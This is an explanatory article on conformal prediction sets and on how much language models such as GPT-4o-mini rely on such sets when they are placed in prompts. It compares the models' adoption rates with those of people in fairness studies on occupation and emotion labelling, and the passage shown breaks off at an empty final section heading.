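# How language models use a prediction set supplied in the prompt: over-reliance, its causes and its link to model capability

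## Prediction sets, and what counts as relying on one too much

A prediction set is a shortlist of labels that is likely to contain the right answer, produced by a classifier, a program that sorts things into categories. The shortlist is usually meant for a person, such as a doctor who gets three possible diagnoses instead of one. Researchers have recently started putting prediction sets into language models' prompts too, and the models choose from the shortlist very often, usually more often than people do. Whether that is too often depends on how reliance is measured and what it is compared with.

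In *Beyond Procedure*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave short biographies to GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and asked for each person's occupation. They told the model that it was an HR expert, listed ten occupations (professor, physician, photographer, journalist, psychologist, teacher, dentist, surgeon, painter and model) and asked it to reply with only one of them. After the biography, they added a shorter list of occupations described as "more likely to be correct". For someone who replaces hips at a teaching hospital, the shorter list might be "surgeon, physician". A control prompt had the same wording without the shorter list. The model answered every version of the prompt five times for each of 2,000 test biographies.

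The ten occupations are the label space, the full set of valid answers. The shorter list is the prediction set. The prompt's phrase "more likely" has no number attached. Liu and colleagues describe their set-up as including a statement of how reliable the set is, but of the four prompt templates they print, only the one for audio clips has a slot for a confidence level. The biography prompt would therefore read the same whether the shortlist was right 60% or 99% of the time.

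### How a classifier makes the shortlist

The shortlists came from a separate, much simpler classifier, which gave each of the ten occupations a probability. Such probabilities are often overconfident, so a shortlist made by adding up the top few until they reach 90% may contain the right occupation less than 90% of the time. Conformal prediction addresses this by using cases with known answers to find out how inclusive the shortlist has to be. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) sets out the steps of the most common version, split conformal prediction. The example below follows those steps with invented numbers and a target of 90%.

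1. Choose a score that is high when a label fits badly. The simplest is one minus the classifier's probability for that label. If "surgeon" gets 0.48, its score is 0.52.
2. Take some biographies that the classifier never saw in training, the calibration data, and work out the score of the *right* label in each. Suppose there are 19 of them, and the four highest scores are 0.66, 0.71, 0.80 and 0.93.
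3. Set the threshold. With n calibration cases, it is the score in position (n + 1) × 0.9, rounded up, counting from the lowest. For n = 19 that is the 18th of the 19 scores, which is 0.80.
4. For a new biography, keep every label with a score of 0.80 or less, which means a probability of at least 0.20. Surgeon (0.48) and physician (0.31) stay. Dentist (0.12) goes, along with everything below it.

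This works because, if the new biography comes from the same source as the other 19, the score of its right label is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the ranking. It therefore lands among the lowest 18 with probability 18/20, or 90%, and whenever it does, the right label is in the set. This holds even for a bad classifier, which just produces longer lists. If the scores are random noise, as Angelopoulos and Bates point out, the set is a random sample of the label space, large enough to include the right label at the required rate.

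Set size therefore varies. A biography with "professor" at 0.91 yields a set of one, while a vague biography might leave three occupations above the threshold. Liu and colleagues calibrated on 10,000 biographies, with a score that also uses the ranking of the labels. Under their basic method, the average set had 1.68 occupations, and about 61% of the sets had only one, which made them single recommendations.

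### What 90% coverage means for one case

Coverage is the share of cases in which the prediction set contains the right label. The rest are missed cases. In the biography experiment the target was 90%, and the basic method reached 89.5% on the test biographies.

Coverage is an average, so it can hide differences between groups. Angelopoulos and Bates give the example of a population with two groups, one making up 90% of people and the other 10%. A method whose sets always contain the right label for the first group and never for the second still has 90% coverage. A guarantee for each individual case would be better, but *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) reviews proofs that no method can give one without assumptions about the data. In the biographies, coverage differed slightly between groups, at 90.9% for women and 88.2% for men.

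Average coverage can also differ from 90% for a particular classifier, because the guarantee averages over repeated draws of the calibration data and a classifier is built from only one. With 1,000 calibration cases, long-run coverage typically falls between 88% and 92%, according to Angelopoulos and Bates. Their formula gives a standard deviation of about 6.5 percentage points for the toy example with 19 cases, so a "90%" method could easily have 83% coverage. The argument about ranks also fails if the new cases come from a different source than the calibration data. In *Conformal Prediction with Large Language Models for Multi-Choice Question Answering*, Kumar, Lu and colleagues (2023) calibrated sets on high-school computer science questions, tested them on business ethics questions and got coverage of around 83%.

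So a reader who sees "surgeon, physician" and thinks "there is a 90% chance it's one of these two" is making a common mistake. Someone who has read the biography might have good reason to put the chance at 99%, or at 30%. In *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) find this mistake in the applied literature and compare it to a common misreading of confidence intervals. They also stress that a set alone doesn't rank its members. The classifier scored surgeon well above physician, but the list in the prompt doesn't show this.

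### Adoption is not reliance

Given the set "surgeon, physician", a model can answer in three ways. It can choose a label from the set. It can make a departure, which is a valid label from outside the set, such as "dentist". Or it can give an invalid answer, such as "orthopaedist", which may well describe the person fairly but is not one of the ten labels. Whether the set contains the right label determines which of the first two kinds of answer can be correct.

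| Answer | Right label in the set | Missed case |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the set | right or wrong | always wrong |
| Departure | always wrong | right or wrong |
| Invalid answer | always wrong | always wrong |

Liu and colleagues measure the adoption rate as the share of answers that lie inside the set, so non-adoption includes both valid answers from outside the set and invalid answers. These are different failures to follow the list, and the second is not negligible. In the biography task, 9.3% of the answers from outside the set were invalid.

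A model can score high on adoption without ever seeing the set, so adoption doesn't quite capture how far the model actually uses the set as a decision aid, which is how Liu and colleagues describe it. In the control condition, where the prompt didn't contain the set, GPT-4o-mini was right 79.0% of the time. At most 10.5% of its answers were right answers to cases that the set missed, so at least 68.5% were right answers to covered cases and therefore inside the set. The true share inside the set is probably a good deal higher, since biographies that are easy for the model tend to be easy for the classifier too, and some of the model's wrong answers will also be in the set. Blind guessing among ten occupations would land inside a set of average size about 17% of the time.

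A competent model, then, will have a high adoption rate even if it ignores the set. Liu and colleagues define adoption in the control condition as zero because there is no set to adopt from. That may be harmless for their purpose, which is to compare the fairness of different ways of building sets. But studying reliance requires knowing how often the control answers would have fallen inside the set that the model did not see, and this definition removes that baseline.

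Reliance is how much showing the set changes a model's answers, so measuring it requires the same model's answers with and without the set. Suppose that over five runs without the set, a model answers "dentist" three times and "surgeon" twice. With "surgeon, physician" in the prompt, it answers "surgeon" all five times. The adoption rate is 100%, but two of the five answers would have been in the set anyway, so the set changed three. Repeated runs are needed because a model's answers vary from run to run, and comparing single runs would count some of that variation as the set's influence. A full comparison would also include changes within the set, such as from "surgeon" to "physician", which the adoption rate misses.

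People's use of prediction sets is ambiguous in the same way. Hullman and colleagues cite an image-labelling study in which some participants chose a label first and then checked whether it was in the set, while others used the set to narrow down the labels they considered. Both would count as adoption, even though the set changed nothing for participants in the first group whose label was already in it.

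### How researchers measure advice-taking in people

Psychologists met this problem long before anyone gave advice to a language model, and their standard experiment deals with it by asking twice. A participant (the "judge") makes an estimate, sees an adviser's estimate, and then gives a final one. The weight of advice is the fraction of the distance that the judge moved:

(final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

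If someone guesses that two cities are 200 km apart, is told 300 km and settles on 230 km, the weight of advice is 0.3, because they moved 30% of the way to the advice. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 participants. People moved 32% of the way when the description of the adviser suggested low quality, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested high quality. Moving about halfway would usually be sensible, because the average of two independent, well-meant estimates tends to beat either one. Studies therefore typically find that people take too little advice, which matters when models are compared with them.

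*In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* repeats Soll and Larrick's warning that a mean weight of 0.3 on advice, the usual result, does not necessarily mean that each person blends their own estimate with the advice. People would produce the same mean if they fully accepted the advice on three trials in ten and ignored it on the other seven.

Weight of advice also has no obvious meaning for occupations, since there is no point three-tenths of the way from dentist to surgeon. For labels, researchers use the switch fraction, which is how often people abandon their first answer for the adviser's. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) explains that simple agreement is inadequate because it lumps together people who followed the advice and people who already thought the same thing. *Effect of Confidence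 and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) tracked both agreement and switching in a task where participants predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Switching is much the stricter measure there, because with only two possible answers, a participant who guessed at random would agree with the AI half the time.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) defines the level of reliance as the probability that the final answer matches the AI's recommendation, given that the recommendation differs from the judge's own answer. Reliance is therefore undefined when the two agree. The natural extension to prediction sets is to take only the cases where the unaided answer falls outside the set and measure how often the answer moves inside once the set is supplied. This measurement is cleaner with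 a language model than with a person, because a person who has committed to a first answer may stick to it, whereas a model can be run separately with and without the set, so neither run affects the other.

### The perfect judge

Studies mostly report adoption rates, though, and these are useful even without a baseline. A judge who always gives the right answer would answer from inside the set whenever it contains the right label and depart from it otherwise, so the judge's adoption rate would equal the set's coverage, for example 90% adoption at 90% coverage.

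Now let an imperfect judge have adoption rate *a* on cases with coverage *c*. Each answer from inside the set falls either on a covered case or on a missed one. Covered cases are a share *c* of the total, so the inside answers that fall on them cannot exceed *c*. The remainder, at least *a* − *c*, must fall on missed cases, where every label in the set is wrong. Hence:

share of cases answered wrongly from inside the set ≥ *a* − *c*

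If the sets contain the correct answer for 900 of 1,000 biographies and the judge answers from inside the set 960 times, at least 60 of its answers are wrong because they come from sets that omit the correct one. The judge therefore stays inside the set in at least 60% of the 100 missed cases. The adoption rates that Liu and colleagues report for GPT-4o-mini on the biographies are all above coverage, so the bound applies there. The calculation should use the coverage measured on those same cases, not the advertised 90%, because adoption exceeds coverage by only a few points, and a coverage shortfall of one or two points is large relative to that gap.

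The bound is only a minimum. A judge could stay inside the set on all 100 missed cases and needlessly depart from it on 100 covered ones. The adoption rate would then be 90%, the same as the perfect judge's, despite 200 errors. Matching the benchmark rate therefore doesn't show that a judge uses the sets well.

An adoption rate above coverage proves that there were errors but not that the judgement was bad, because the perfect judge has information that no real judge has. For example, a clerk might get the shortlist along with a biography in a language the clerk cannot read. The clerk cannot tell when the list omits the right answer, so the sensible policy is to pick from it every time. If coverage is 90%, the clerk's adoption rate is still 100%, and the clerk gets every case wrong where the list omits the right answer.

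Hullman and colleagues make the same argument about a doctor who looks at a photograph of a patient's skin. The visible features occur most often with melanoma, so the doctor judges melanoma the most likely diagnosis, but the patient has psoriasis. Marking the doctor down for this confuses the decision with its outcome. It can also be right to follow up on melanoma even when psoriasis is more likely, because missing a melanoma is much worse than doing a needless test.

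Much of the literature nonetheless defines over-reliance by outcome, as accepting advice that turns out to be wrong. Guo and colleagues show that this leads to contradictions. In many experiments, people working with an AI do worse than the AI alone, which suggests that they should have followed it more. Yet in breakdowns of the errors, the main source of loss is people accepting the AI's wrong recommendations, which suggests the opposite. Guo and colleagues instead compare a person with a rational decision-maker who sees the same information, and call it over-reliance when the person follows the AI more often than that decision-maker would. They also separate following too often from following on the wrong occasions, since two people can follow the AI equally often while one is far better at choosing when to do so.

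For prediction sets, over-reliance therefore means following the set when the judge's own evidence gave enough reason to leave it. How much evidence is enough depends on the odds. We can't tell from an adoption rate whether the judge had any such evidence, but a model's unaided answers give at least a hint. Suppose a person is a dentist, and a model reliably answers "dentist" when it sees only the biography but switches to "surgeon" once the shortlist appears. The biography then contained grounds for leaving the set, and the model had been able to use them. If its unaided answer was "painter", the set didn't replace a correct answer with a wrong one.

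## What people and models did when given the same sets

The best comparison of people with models comes from three papers that share an author, Jesse Cresswell of Layer 6 AI. Two report trials with people. In the third, Liu and colleagues gave sets from similar classifiers to language models, which they used to approximate human participants. They wanted to know which ways of building sets lead to fair decisions.

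### Two trials with people

In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) paid 450 people to each do one of three tasks. Participants named an object in a photograph shown for 0.22 seconds, picked the emotion in a Reddit comment, or said what kind of thing a name in a Wikipedia sentence referred to, such as an athlete or a company. A third worked without help, a third always saw a classifier's three most probable labels, and the rest saw a conformal set, which was shorter when the classifier's confidence was higher. Both kinds of set had the same coverage.

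Participants had several ways to learn how far they could trust the sets. They did 20 practice trials, and after every answer, in practice and in the test, they saw the correct one. More correct answers meant more pay. The screen also gave the coverage: in the emotion task it read "There is a 92% probability the answer is one of", followed by the set. (This wording turns average coverage into a probability for the case at hand, which is the common mistake described earlier.)

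Accuracy was higher with conformal sets than with fixed sets of three on all three tasks. On the emotion task, it was 59.1% with conformal sets and 55.4% with fixed ones. The adoption rate for conformal sets stayed within one percentage point of the stated coverage.

| Task | Stated coverage | Adoption, sets of three | Adoption, conformal sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 94% | 97% | 95% |
| Emotions | 92% | 94% | 92% |
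| Names | 98% | 99% | 99% |

Cresswell and colleagues suggest that the varying size of conformal sets may help people see when to trust them. A simpler explanation is that the conformal sets in the object task had 1.68 labels on average, so a set of three was more likely to include the answer the participant would have given anyway.

They also reran the object task with a weaker classifier, whose stated coverage was only about 80%. Adoption was again close to coverage. People may have adjusted their trust, but someone who ignored the sets would also answer outside them more often when more of the sets were wrong. Counting how often the control group's answers fall inside the sets they never saw would distinguish the two explanations.

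Adoption that matches coverage doesn't mean that people used the sets well. In the emotion task, 92% of answers came from the set and 59% of all answers were right, so at least 33% were wrong answers from inside the set. About 8% of sets omitted the right emotion, so in at least 25% of cases the participant picked a wrong emotion from a set that contained the right one. Always choosing the classifier's top answer would have been right 67% of the time. Hullman and colleagues argue that the best use of a conformal set is underdefined, because a decision-maker could reasonably follow several different strategies. Human adoption rates are a useful comparison for models, but not a standard that models ought to meet.

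The second trial used the tasks that Liu and colleagues later gave to models. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2024) recruited 600 people, who each did 50 test trials. There were three tasks:

- FACET: photographs of people, with 20 possible occupations. Each photograph stayed up for one second.
- BiosBias: the biographies from the previous section, with ten possible occupations.
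- RAVDESS: recordings of actors saying short phrases in one of eight emotions.

The practice trials, the feedback and the stated coverage were as before, and each correct answer earned a bonus of one penny.

This experiment tested whether prediction sets help equally with cases from different groups of people. The researchers grouped the people in the data by apparent age in the photograph task and by gender in the other two tasks. Some participants saw marginal sets, which use a single threshold for everybody. Others saw Mondrian sets, which use a separate threshold calibrated for each group so that every group gets coverage of about 90%. Researchers had widely assumed that equal coverage was the fair choice.

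The table gives odds ratios. A ratio of 1.46 means the odds of a correct answer were 46% higher with the sets than without them, and a ratio below 1 means the odds were lower with the sets.

| Task | Group | Marginal sets | Mondrian sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| FACET | Younger | 1.34 | 1.37 |
| FACET | Middle | 1.20 | 1.19 |
| FACET | Older | 1.08 | 0.91 |
| FACET | Unknown age | 1.06 | 0.91 |
| BiosBias | Women | 1.46 | 1.91 |
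| BiosBias | Men | 1.63 | 1.44 |
| RAVDESS | Women | 1.34 | 1.43 |
| RAVDESS | Men | 1.36 | 1.12 |

Cresswell and colleagues measured disparity between groups by dividing the largest odds ratio in a task by the smallest. With marginal sets, the largest was 26% higher than the smallest in FACET, 12% higher in BiosBias and 1% higher in RAVDESS. Mondrian sets, which equalize coverage across groups, increased the disparity in all three tasks, to 51%, 33% and 28%. Some of the individual odds ratios are uncertain (neither of the two values of 0.91 is statistically significant), so the consistency across tasks is stronger evidence than any single ratio.

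The size of the sets explains this result. If the classifier is less accurate on photographs of older people, the only way to raise their coverage to 90% is to put more labels in their sets, while younger people's sets get shorter. In FACET, the largest difference in average set size between age groups was 0.75 labels with marginal sets and 3.16 with Mondrian sets. Longer sets help people less, and in the first trial people did best when the set had a single label.

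Cresswell and colleagues also checked whether groups benefited unequally because people relied on the sets more for some groups than for others. They found no strong link between differences in adoption and differences in benefit, and the experiment with the fairest outcome had the largest difference in adoption.

### Models in place of participants

Liu and colleagues wanted to compare five ways of building sets, which would have been slow and expensive with people. Each human trial cost about £1,500 in participant payments, while 60,000 answers to the biography task from GPT-4o-mini cost $0.82. They also point out that models don't tire or learn as they go. They present the method as a cheap first test that can show where human trials are worth running.

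| Task | Label space | Test cases | Language model | Runs per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FACET | 20 occupations | 1,400 | Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct | 8 |
| BiosBias | 10 occupations | 2,000 | GPT-4o-mini | 5 |
| RAVDESS | 8 emotions | 360 | GPT-4o-audio-preview | 5 |
| ACSIncome | 10 income brackets | 10,000 | Qwen2.5-7B | 4 |

The last task, which uses US census data, has no human results to compare with. Each case went to the model in six versions, five with sets built in different ways and one with no set, so the census task alone produced 240,000 answers. Different tasks used different models because the tasks needed models that could handle images or sound, so a difference between two rows could come from the task or from the model.

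The image, census and biography prompts describe the labels in the set as "more likely to be correct" but give no coverage level. They also require a label with no explanation, so the model can't weigh the set against the evidence in writing. The audio prompt gives the coverage level and tells the model to consider tone, pitch and energy first, but it also requires a one-word answer.

Two of the control prompts also differ from the versions with the set in ways other than the missing set. In the audio task, the control version repeats the full list of emotions at the end. In the census task, the printed control version leaves out the person's race. The biography and image prompts have no such differences.

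The models therefore worked under quite different conditions from the people. A participant who went through 20 practice trials and 50 test trials with 90% coverage would have seen the set miss the correct answer about seven times, and so would have had a reason to look for misses. The models got no practice or feedback, and outside the audio task they had only the word "likely" to indicate how reliable the set was. However, the image model was not limited to a one-second view of each image, as people were.

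Only the models could give an invalid answer, because people also chose from options on a screen. The models therefore chose a valid answer outside the set less often than their adoption rates suggest.

### Adoption rates side by side

Liu and colleagues compare adoption by people and models for the tasks and methods that the two studies share. The last column of the table below is adoption minus coverage, the bound from the previous section. It is the smallest possible share of cases in which the model gave a wrong answer from a set that omitted the right one.

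| Task and sets | Group | People's adoption (%) | Model's adoption (%) | Coverage of model's sets (%) | Model wrong from a failed set, at least (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FACET, marginal | Younger | 94.79 | 98.23 | 95.29 | 2.9 |
| FACET, marginal | Middle | 92.82 | 96.52 | 88.61 | 7.9 |
| FACET, marginal | Older | 91.66 | 90.66 | 84.62 | 6.0 |
| FACET, marginal | Unknown age | 96.76 | 99.01 | 89.47 | 9.5 |
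| BiosBias, marginal | Women | 92.31 | 95.22 | 90.92 | 4.3 |
| BiosBias, marginal | Men | 93.87 | 98.20 | 88.17 | 10.0 |
| BiosBias, Mondrian | Women | 92.30 | 92.07 | 89.89 | 2.2 |
| BiosBias, Mondrian | Men | 94.48 | 97.36 | 90.11 | 7.3 |
| RAVDESS, marginal | Women | 90.67 | 91.89 | 91.11 | 0.8 |
| RAVDESS, marginal | Men | 87.97 | 92.44 | 85.56 | 6.9 |
| RAVDESS, Mondrian | Women | 91.95 | 90.00 | about 87.5 | about 2.5 |
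| RAVDESS, Mondrian | Men | 92.20 | 94.11 | about 87.5 | about 6.6 |

The model adopted more often than people in nine of the twelve rows. People adopted more often for photographs of older people, and for women with Mondrian sets in both BiosBias and RAVDESS. All three differences are small. The BiosBias difference is 0.23 percentage points, or about three of the roughly 1,200 answers participants gave about women. There were only 91 photographs of older people, so a gap of one percentage point there is less than one photograph. Liu and colleagues report no margins of error for adoption, and many of the smaller differences could be noise.

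The row for men's biographies with marginal sets is harder to dismiss. Adoption was 98.20% and coverage 88.17%, so in at least 10 of every 100 cases the model gave a wrong answer from a set that didn't contain the right one. The set failed in only about 12 of every 100 cases, so the model still answered from it in at least 85% of the failures. For women, the model did this in at least 4.3 of every 100 cases, or a little under half of the failures.

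Set size doesn't explain why models adopted the sets more often for men than for women. An answer is more likely to fall in a larger set by chance, but the marginal sets were almost the same size, averaging 1.70 labels for men and 1.65 for women. People also adopted the sets slightly more often for men in the biographies, though the gap was about half as large as the models'.

The sets were not identical, despite this section's title. Liu and colleagues used the same kinds of classifier as the human trial but tuned and calibrated the sets again. This made little difference to coverage for photographs and biographies, but for speech, coverage was about 91% for the people's sets and about 88% for the model's. Sets that miss the right answer more often deserve less trust, so comparing raw adoption for speech makes the model look better than it should. The next table combines the groups, weighted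 by their share of the test data, and compares adoption with coverage for people and for the model.

| Task and sets | People: adoption | People: coverage | People: difference | Model: adoption | Model: coverage | Model: difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FACET, marginal | 94.0 | 89.7 | +4.3 | 97.0 | 89.9 | +7.1 |
| BiosBias, marginal | 93.1 | 89.8 | +3.3 | 96.8 | 89.5 | +7.3 |
| BiosBias, Mondrian | 93.4 | 89.1 | +4.3 | 94.8 | 90.0 | +4.8 |
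| RAVDESS, marginal | 89.3 | 90.8 | −1.5 | 92.2 | 88.3 | +3.8 |
| RAVDESS, Mondrian | 92.1 | 91.4 | +0.7 | 92.1 | 87.5 | +4.6 |

In the last row, people and the model had the same adoption rate, 92.1%, but the model's sets were worse, so the equal rates don't imply equal reliance.

With this correction, the model is further above coverage than people are in all five rows. The gap is about three to five points in four of the rows but only half a point in the third. Half a point is well within the noise, because people saw only a sample of the test cases, and coverage in that sample could easily differ by a point from coverage in the whole test set.

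People's adoption rates were also above coverage in four rows out of five. So people also gave wrong answers from sets that missed the correct answer, at a rate of at least three or four in 100 for photographs and biographies. People and these models differ in degree. Liu and colleagues read the models' higher rates as a sign that models closely follow the prompt and rely on the set, and they add that they saw this more with more capable models. The adoption rates alone can't establish the first claim, because the comparison lacks the baseline from the previous section, which is how often each side's unaided answers would have been in the set.

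### Why reliance matters when a model stands in for a person

A model standing in for a person should react to a change in the sets roughly as a person would, though it doesn't have to be as accurate. Suppose one method produces poor sets for men. Those sets will have their full effect on the answers of someone who always follows them, and less effect on the answers of someone who often overrules them. A model that relies on the sets too heavily could therefore make a method look less fair than it would be when people use it.

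Liu and colleagues tried to deal with this by adjusting for adoption. For each case and method they took the share of runs in which the model was right, and fitted a regression of this form:

log-odds of a correct answer ~ method × group + difficulty + adoption

The multiplication sign means each method can have a different effect in each group. Difficulty is the size of the marginal set for that case, so it is the same whichever set is in the prompt. The regression in the human trial was similar but had no adoption term. The disparity is again the largest odds ratio divided by the smallest, and Liu and colleagues subtract one to get a percentage.

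With the adoption term included, the models reproduced the main result from the human trial. Mondrian sets were less fair than marginal sets in all three shared tasks, though the sizes of the differences didn't match those in the human trial.

| Disparity between groups (%) | Marginal sets, people | Marginal sets, model | Mondrian sets, people | Mondrian sets, model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FACET | 26 | 9.0 | 51 | 38 |
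| BiosBias | 12 | 6.9 | 33 | 8.1 |
| RAVDESS | 1.0 | 11 | 28 | 79 |

When they left adoption out for the biographies, the order reversed, with a disparity of 27.4% for marginal sets and 9.9% for Mondrian sets. They attribute the reversal to the 98.20% adoption rate for men. The model followed the marginal sets so closely for men, they argue, that men benefited disproportionately, which distorted the comparison.

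That explanation doesn't fit well with the paper's other figures. In the regression without adoption, marginal sets raised the odds of a correct answer by 31% for men and 3% for women. But the reported accuracies show women gaining more, from 80.43% to 82.64%, while men went from 77.58% to 78.89%. Converting those accuracies to odds ratios gives 1.16 for women and 1.08 for men, a disparity of about 7%. The same calculation for Mondrian sets gives about 9%. So even on unadjusted accuracies, the two methods rank in the same order as in the human trial.

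Adjusting for difficulty shouldn't change this much, since a biography is equally difficult with every set. Perhaps the regression without adoption used a different run or a different split of the data. Either way, the reversal is weak evidence that reliance distorts fairness rankings, though the general worry is reasonable.

The order with adoption included is also uncertain. Liu and colleagues resampled the model's answers 1,000 times. For the biographies, the average disparity was 9.0% with marginal sets and 9.7% with Mondrian sets, each with a standard error of 0.22. That error appears to describe the average of all 1,000 resamples. One of the other methods had a disparity of 0.3% in the original data but averaged 6.5% over the resamples, with a stated error of 0.16. An average can't shift that far unless individual resamples differ by several points. If that reading is right, the biography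 figures vary by around seven points from one resample to the next, and the difference between 6.9 and 8.1 is probably meaningless. The differences for photographs and speech are much larger.

### The collider objection

Adjusting for adoption at all is also open to a statistical objection. Whether an answer falls inside the set depends on both the quality of the set and the model's own evidence from the case, which makes adoption a collider. If a model answers outside the set, the set was probably bad or the model's own evidence was strong. Among cases with the same adoption rate, set quality and the model's evidence therefore become linked, even if they are unrelated overall. If this link is stronger in one group than in another, adjusting for adoption can create a disparity or hide a real one.

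Liu and colleagues reply that they don't treat the effect of adoption as causal and only want to compare methods at similar levels of reliance. They also fitted a second regression that let the effect of adoption differ between groups. For biographies and photographs, the effect did not differ significantly between groups, and the disparities hardly changed. The disparity for photographs with Mondrian sets, for example, went from 37.7% to 37.4%. The second regression was too unstable to use for speech, which had only 360 recordings. In the census task, some of its coefficients were unreliable, although the disparities stayed the same.

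This only partly answers the objection. Both regressions adjust for adoption, so comparing them can't show whether they should. The disparities also couldn't have changed much, because both regressions have a separate term for every combination of method and group, which keeps their average predictions close to the accuracies in the data whatever else they include.

Adoption also depends partly on the set itself. If one method gets better answers because its sets are easier to trust, a comparison "at comparable levels of reliance" removes some of the benefit it was meant to measure. An experiment that deliberately varied how much the model relied on the set would be more informative, and Liu and colleagues suggest this as future work.

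### When a stand-in can get the order right

*Multi-Round Human–AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2026) studies conversations in which a user and an AI system take turns proposing prediction sets. The researchers also used a language model in place of people for a medical diagnosis task, but recruited real people for a picture puzzle task. Their method kept its error rates near the chosen limits in both. Because the tasks were different, the results can't show whether the simulated users relied on the sets as much as real ones would.

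Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026) ran a more direct test in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*. They gave 14 multimodal models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude 4.8 Opus, adapted versions of five human studies about explanations of AI decisions. One was about when to rely on an AI system's output. When a human study began with a training phase, they put worked examples in the prompt, which is closer to what participants get than the bare prompts in the biography task.

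Kenny and colleagues didn't expect the models to match people's scores. They asked only whether the models put the different explanations in the same order, and they compare this to reading two badly calibrated thermometers. A thermometer that always reads five degrees too high still shows correctly which of two rooms is warmer. Let *H* be the average human score in a condition and *e* the model's error there, so that the model's score is *H* + *e*. For two conditions, 1 and 2, the model is certain to get the order right if

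|*e*₁ − *e*₂| < |*H*₁ − *H*₂|

A large error doesn't change the order of the two conditions if it is similar in both. If the errors differ by more than the human scores do, the order is right only if the errors happen to exaggerate the human difference.

The models' rankings matched the human ones only loosely. One of the human studies found that healthcare professionals improved a classifier most when they saw information about both the data and the model. Twelve of the 14 models gave rankings that correlated positively with the human ranking, but the correlation was clearly above zero for only five. Kenny and colleagues attribute this partly to the small differences between the human conditions, which mean that small errors can change the ranking.

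The same arithmetic works for the disparities in the prediction-set studies:

- **FACET.** The model's figures were too low by 17 points with marginal sets and by 13 with Mondrian sets. These errors differ by 4 points, and the human figures differ by 25, so the order was safe.
- **BiosBias.** The errors differ by about 20 points and the human figures by 21. The order survived by a little over a point.
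- **RAVDESS.** The model's figures were too high by 10 points and 51 points. The errors differ by 41 and the human figures by only 27, so the condition fails. The order came out right because the model exaggerated a difference that was already there.

Liu and colleagues also ran the biography task with Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model from Meta, and got disparities of 50.0% with marginal sets and 66.3% with Mondrian sets. Mondrian sets again produced the larger disparity, as they did with people, but both figures were at least twice the human ones, while GPT-4o-mini's were lower than the human ones. The size of the disparity evidently depends heavily on which model is used in place of people.

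Agreement on the order is also a fairly easy test to pass with only two methods, because random guessing would get the order right on all three tasks one time in eight. The human trial didn't include the other three methods that Liu and colleagues compared, so only the model results support those methods' places in the ranking.

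## The view that following the set is sound use of evidence

A model that answers from the set in 97% of cases may be right to do so. In the biography task, the set contains the right label about nine times in ten and usually has only one or two labels, so most answers from outside it are likely to be wrong.

### The odds in favour of a listed label

How bad a bet they are depends on how often wrong labels get onto the list. The average set in the biography task has 1.68 labels, and the right label accounts for about 0.9 of them. The remaining 0.78 are wrong labels, spread over nine wrong occupations, so the chance that any particular wrong occupation appears is

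(1.68 − 0.9) / 9 ≈ 0.087

If the person is a surgeon, the chance that the list includes "surgeon" and omits "dentist" is about 0.9 × (1 − 0.087), or 0.82. If the person is a dentist, the chance is about 0.087 × 0.1, or 0.0087. By Bayes' rule, such a list multiplies the odds of surgeon against dentist by the ratio of these two chances, which is about 95.

Suppose a model reads the biography and thinks dentist is ten times as likely as surgeon. After seeing the list, it should think surgeon is nine or ten times as likely as dentist. It should answer "dentist" only if the evidence in the biography favours dentist by more than 95 to 1, and few short biographies contain evidence that strong.

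Longer sets are weaker evidence. The census task also has ten labels, but its sets average 5.35 labels, so a wrong income bracket is in the set about 49% of the time. The same calculation gives only 9 to 1. A model that used the sets soundly would therefore depart from them much more often in the census task than in the biography task. Liu and colleagues compare adoption only in the three tasks that people also did, so they don't test this.

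### Why the real odds are probably lower

These illustrative figures rest on assumptions that don't hold in real cases, such as that all wrong labels are equally likely to be listed. The list for a dentist's biography is much more likely to include "surgeon" than "painter". If "surgeon" appeared on 40% of dentists' lists, the factor of 95 would drop to about 20. When a model disagrees with a list, the disputed labels will often be easy to confuse.

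Another assumption is that the sets cover every label equally well. Ding, Fermanian and Salmon (2025), in *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification*, built sets for photographs of 1,081 plant species, most of them rare in the data. Coverage averaged 90% and the sets averaged 1.57 species, but coverage was below 50% for 421 species. The figures for single species are noisy, because many had fewer than ten test photographs. If one of those 421 species is missing from a set, that is very weak evidence against it. This problem should be milder with ten common occupations.

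The most doubtful assumption is that the classifier's mistakes are unrelated to the model's. Both work from the same biography. If a dentist writes mostly about jaw operations, the same sentences may mislead both, and the list then repeats evidence the model has already counted. A reader who could extract everything from the biography would learn nothing from the list, so the list helps only where the classifier picks up something the model misses.

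The published averages allow a rough check. GPT-4o-mini labels 79.0% of biographies correctly without a set. Suppose that, when given a set, it keeps its own answer if the set includes that answer and otherwise picks a label from the set at random. If its mistakes were unrelated to the classifier's, this rule would give the following results.

- It would keep the 89.5% of its right answers that are in the set, which is 70.7% of all cases.
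- Of the 21.0% of cases that it gets wrong alone, its answer would be outside the set in about 91%. The set would contain the right label in about 90% of those, and a random pick would find it a little over 70% of the time. This adds about 12 points.

The total is about 83%. The model reached 80.7%, even though it could read the biography and did not have to pick at random. Its mistakes probably overlap with the classifier's.

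Overlap doesn't always favour leaving the set, though. If the same biographies are easy for both the model and the system that produced the set, the set will rarely omit the right label when the model has it right, perhaps 3% of the time instead of 10%. An omission is then stronger evidence against the model's answer. But biographies that mislead the model may also produce worse sets, which would make an omission weaker evidence. The published averages can't show which effect is larger.

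### Accuracy with and without the sets

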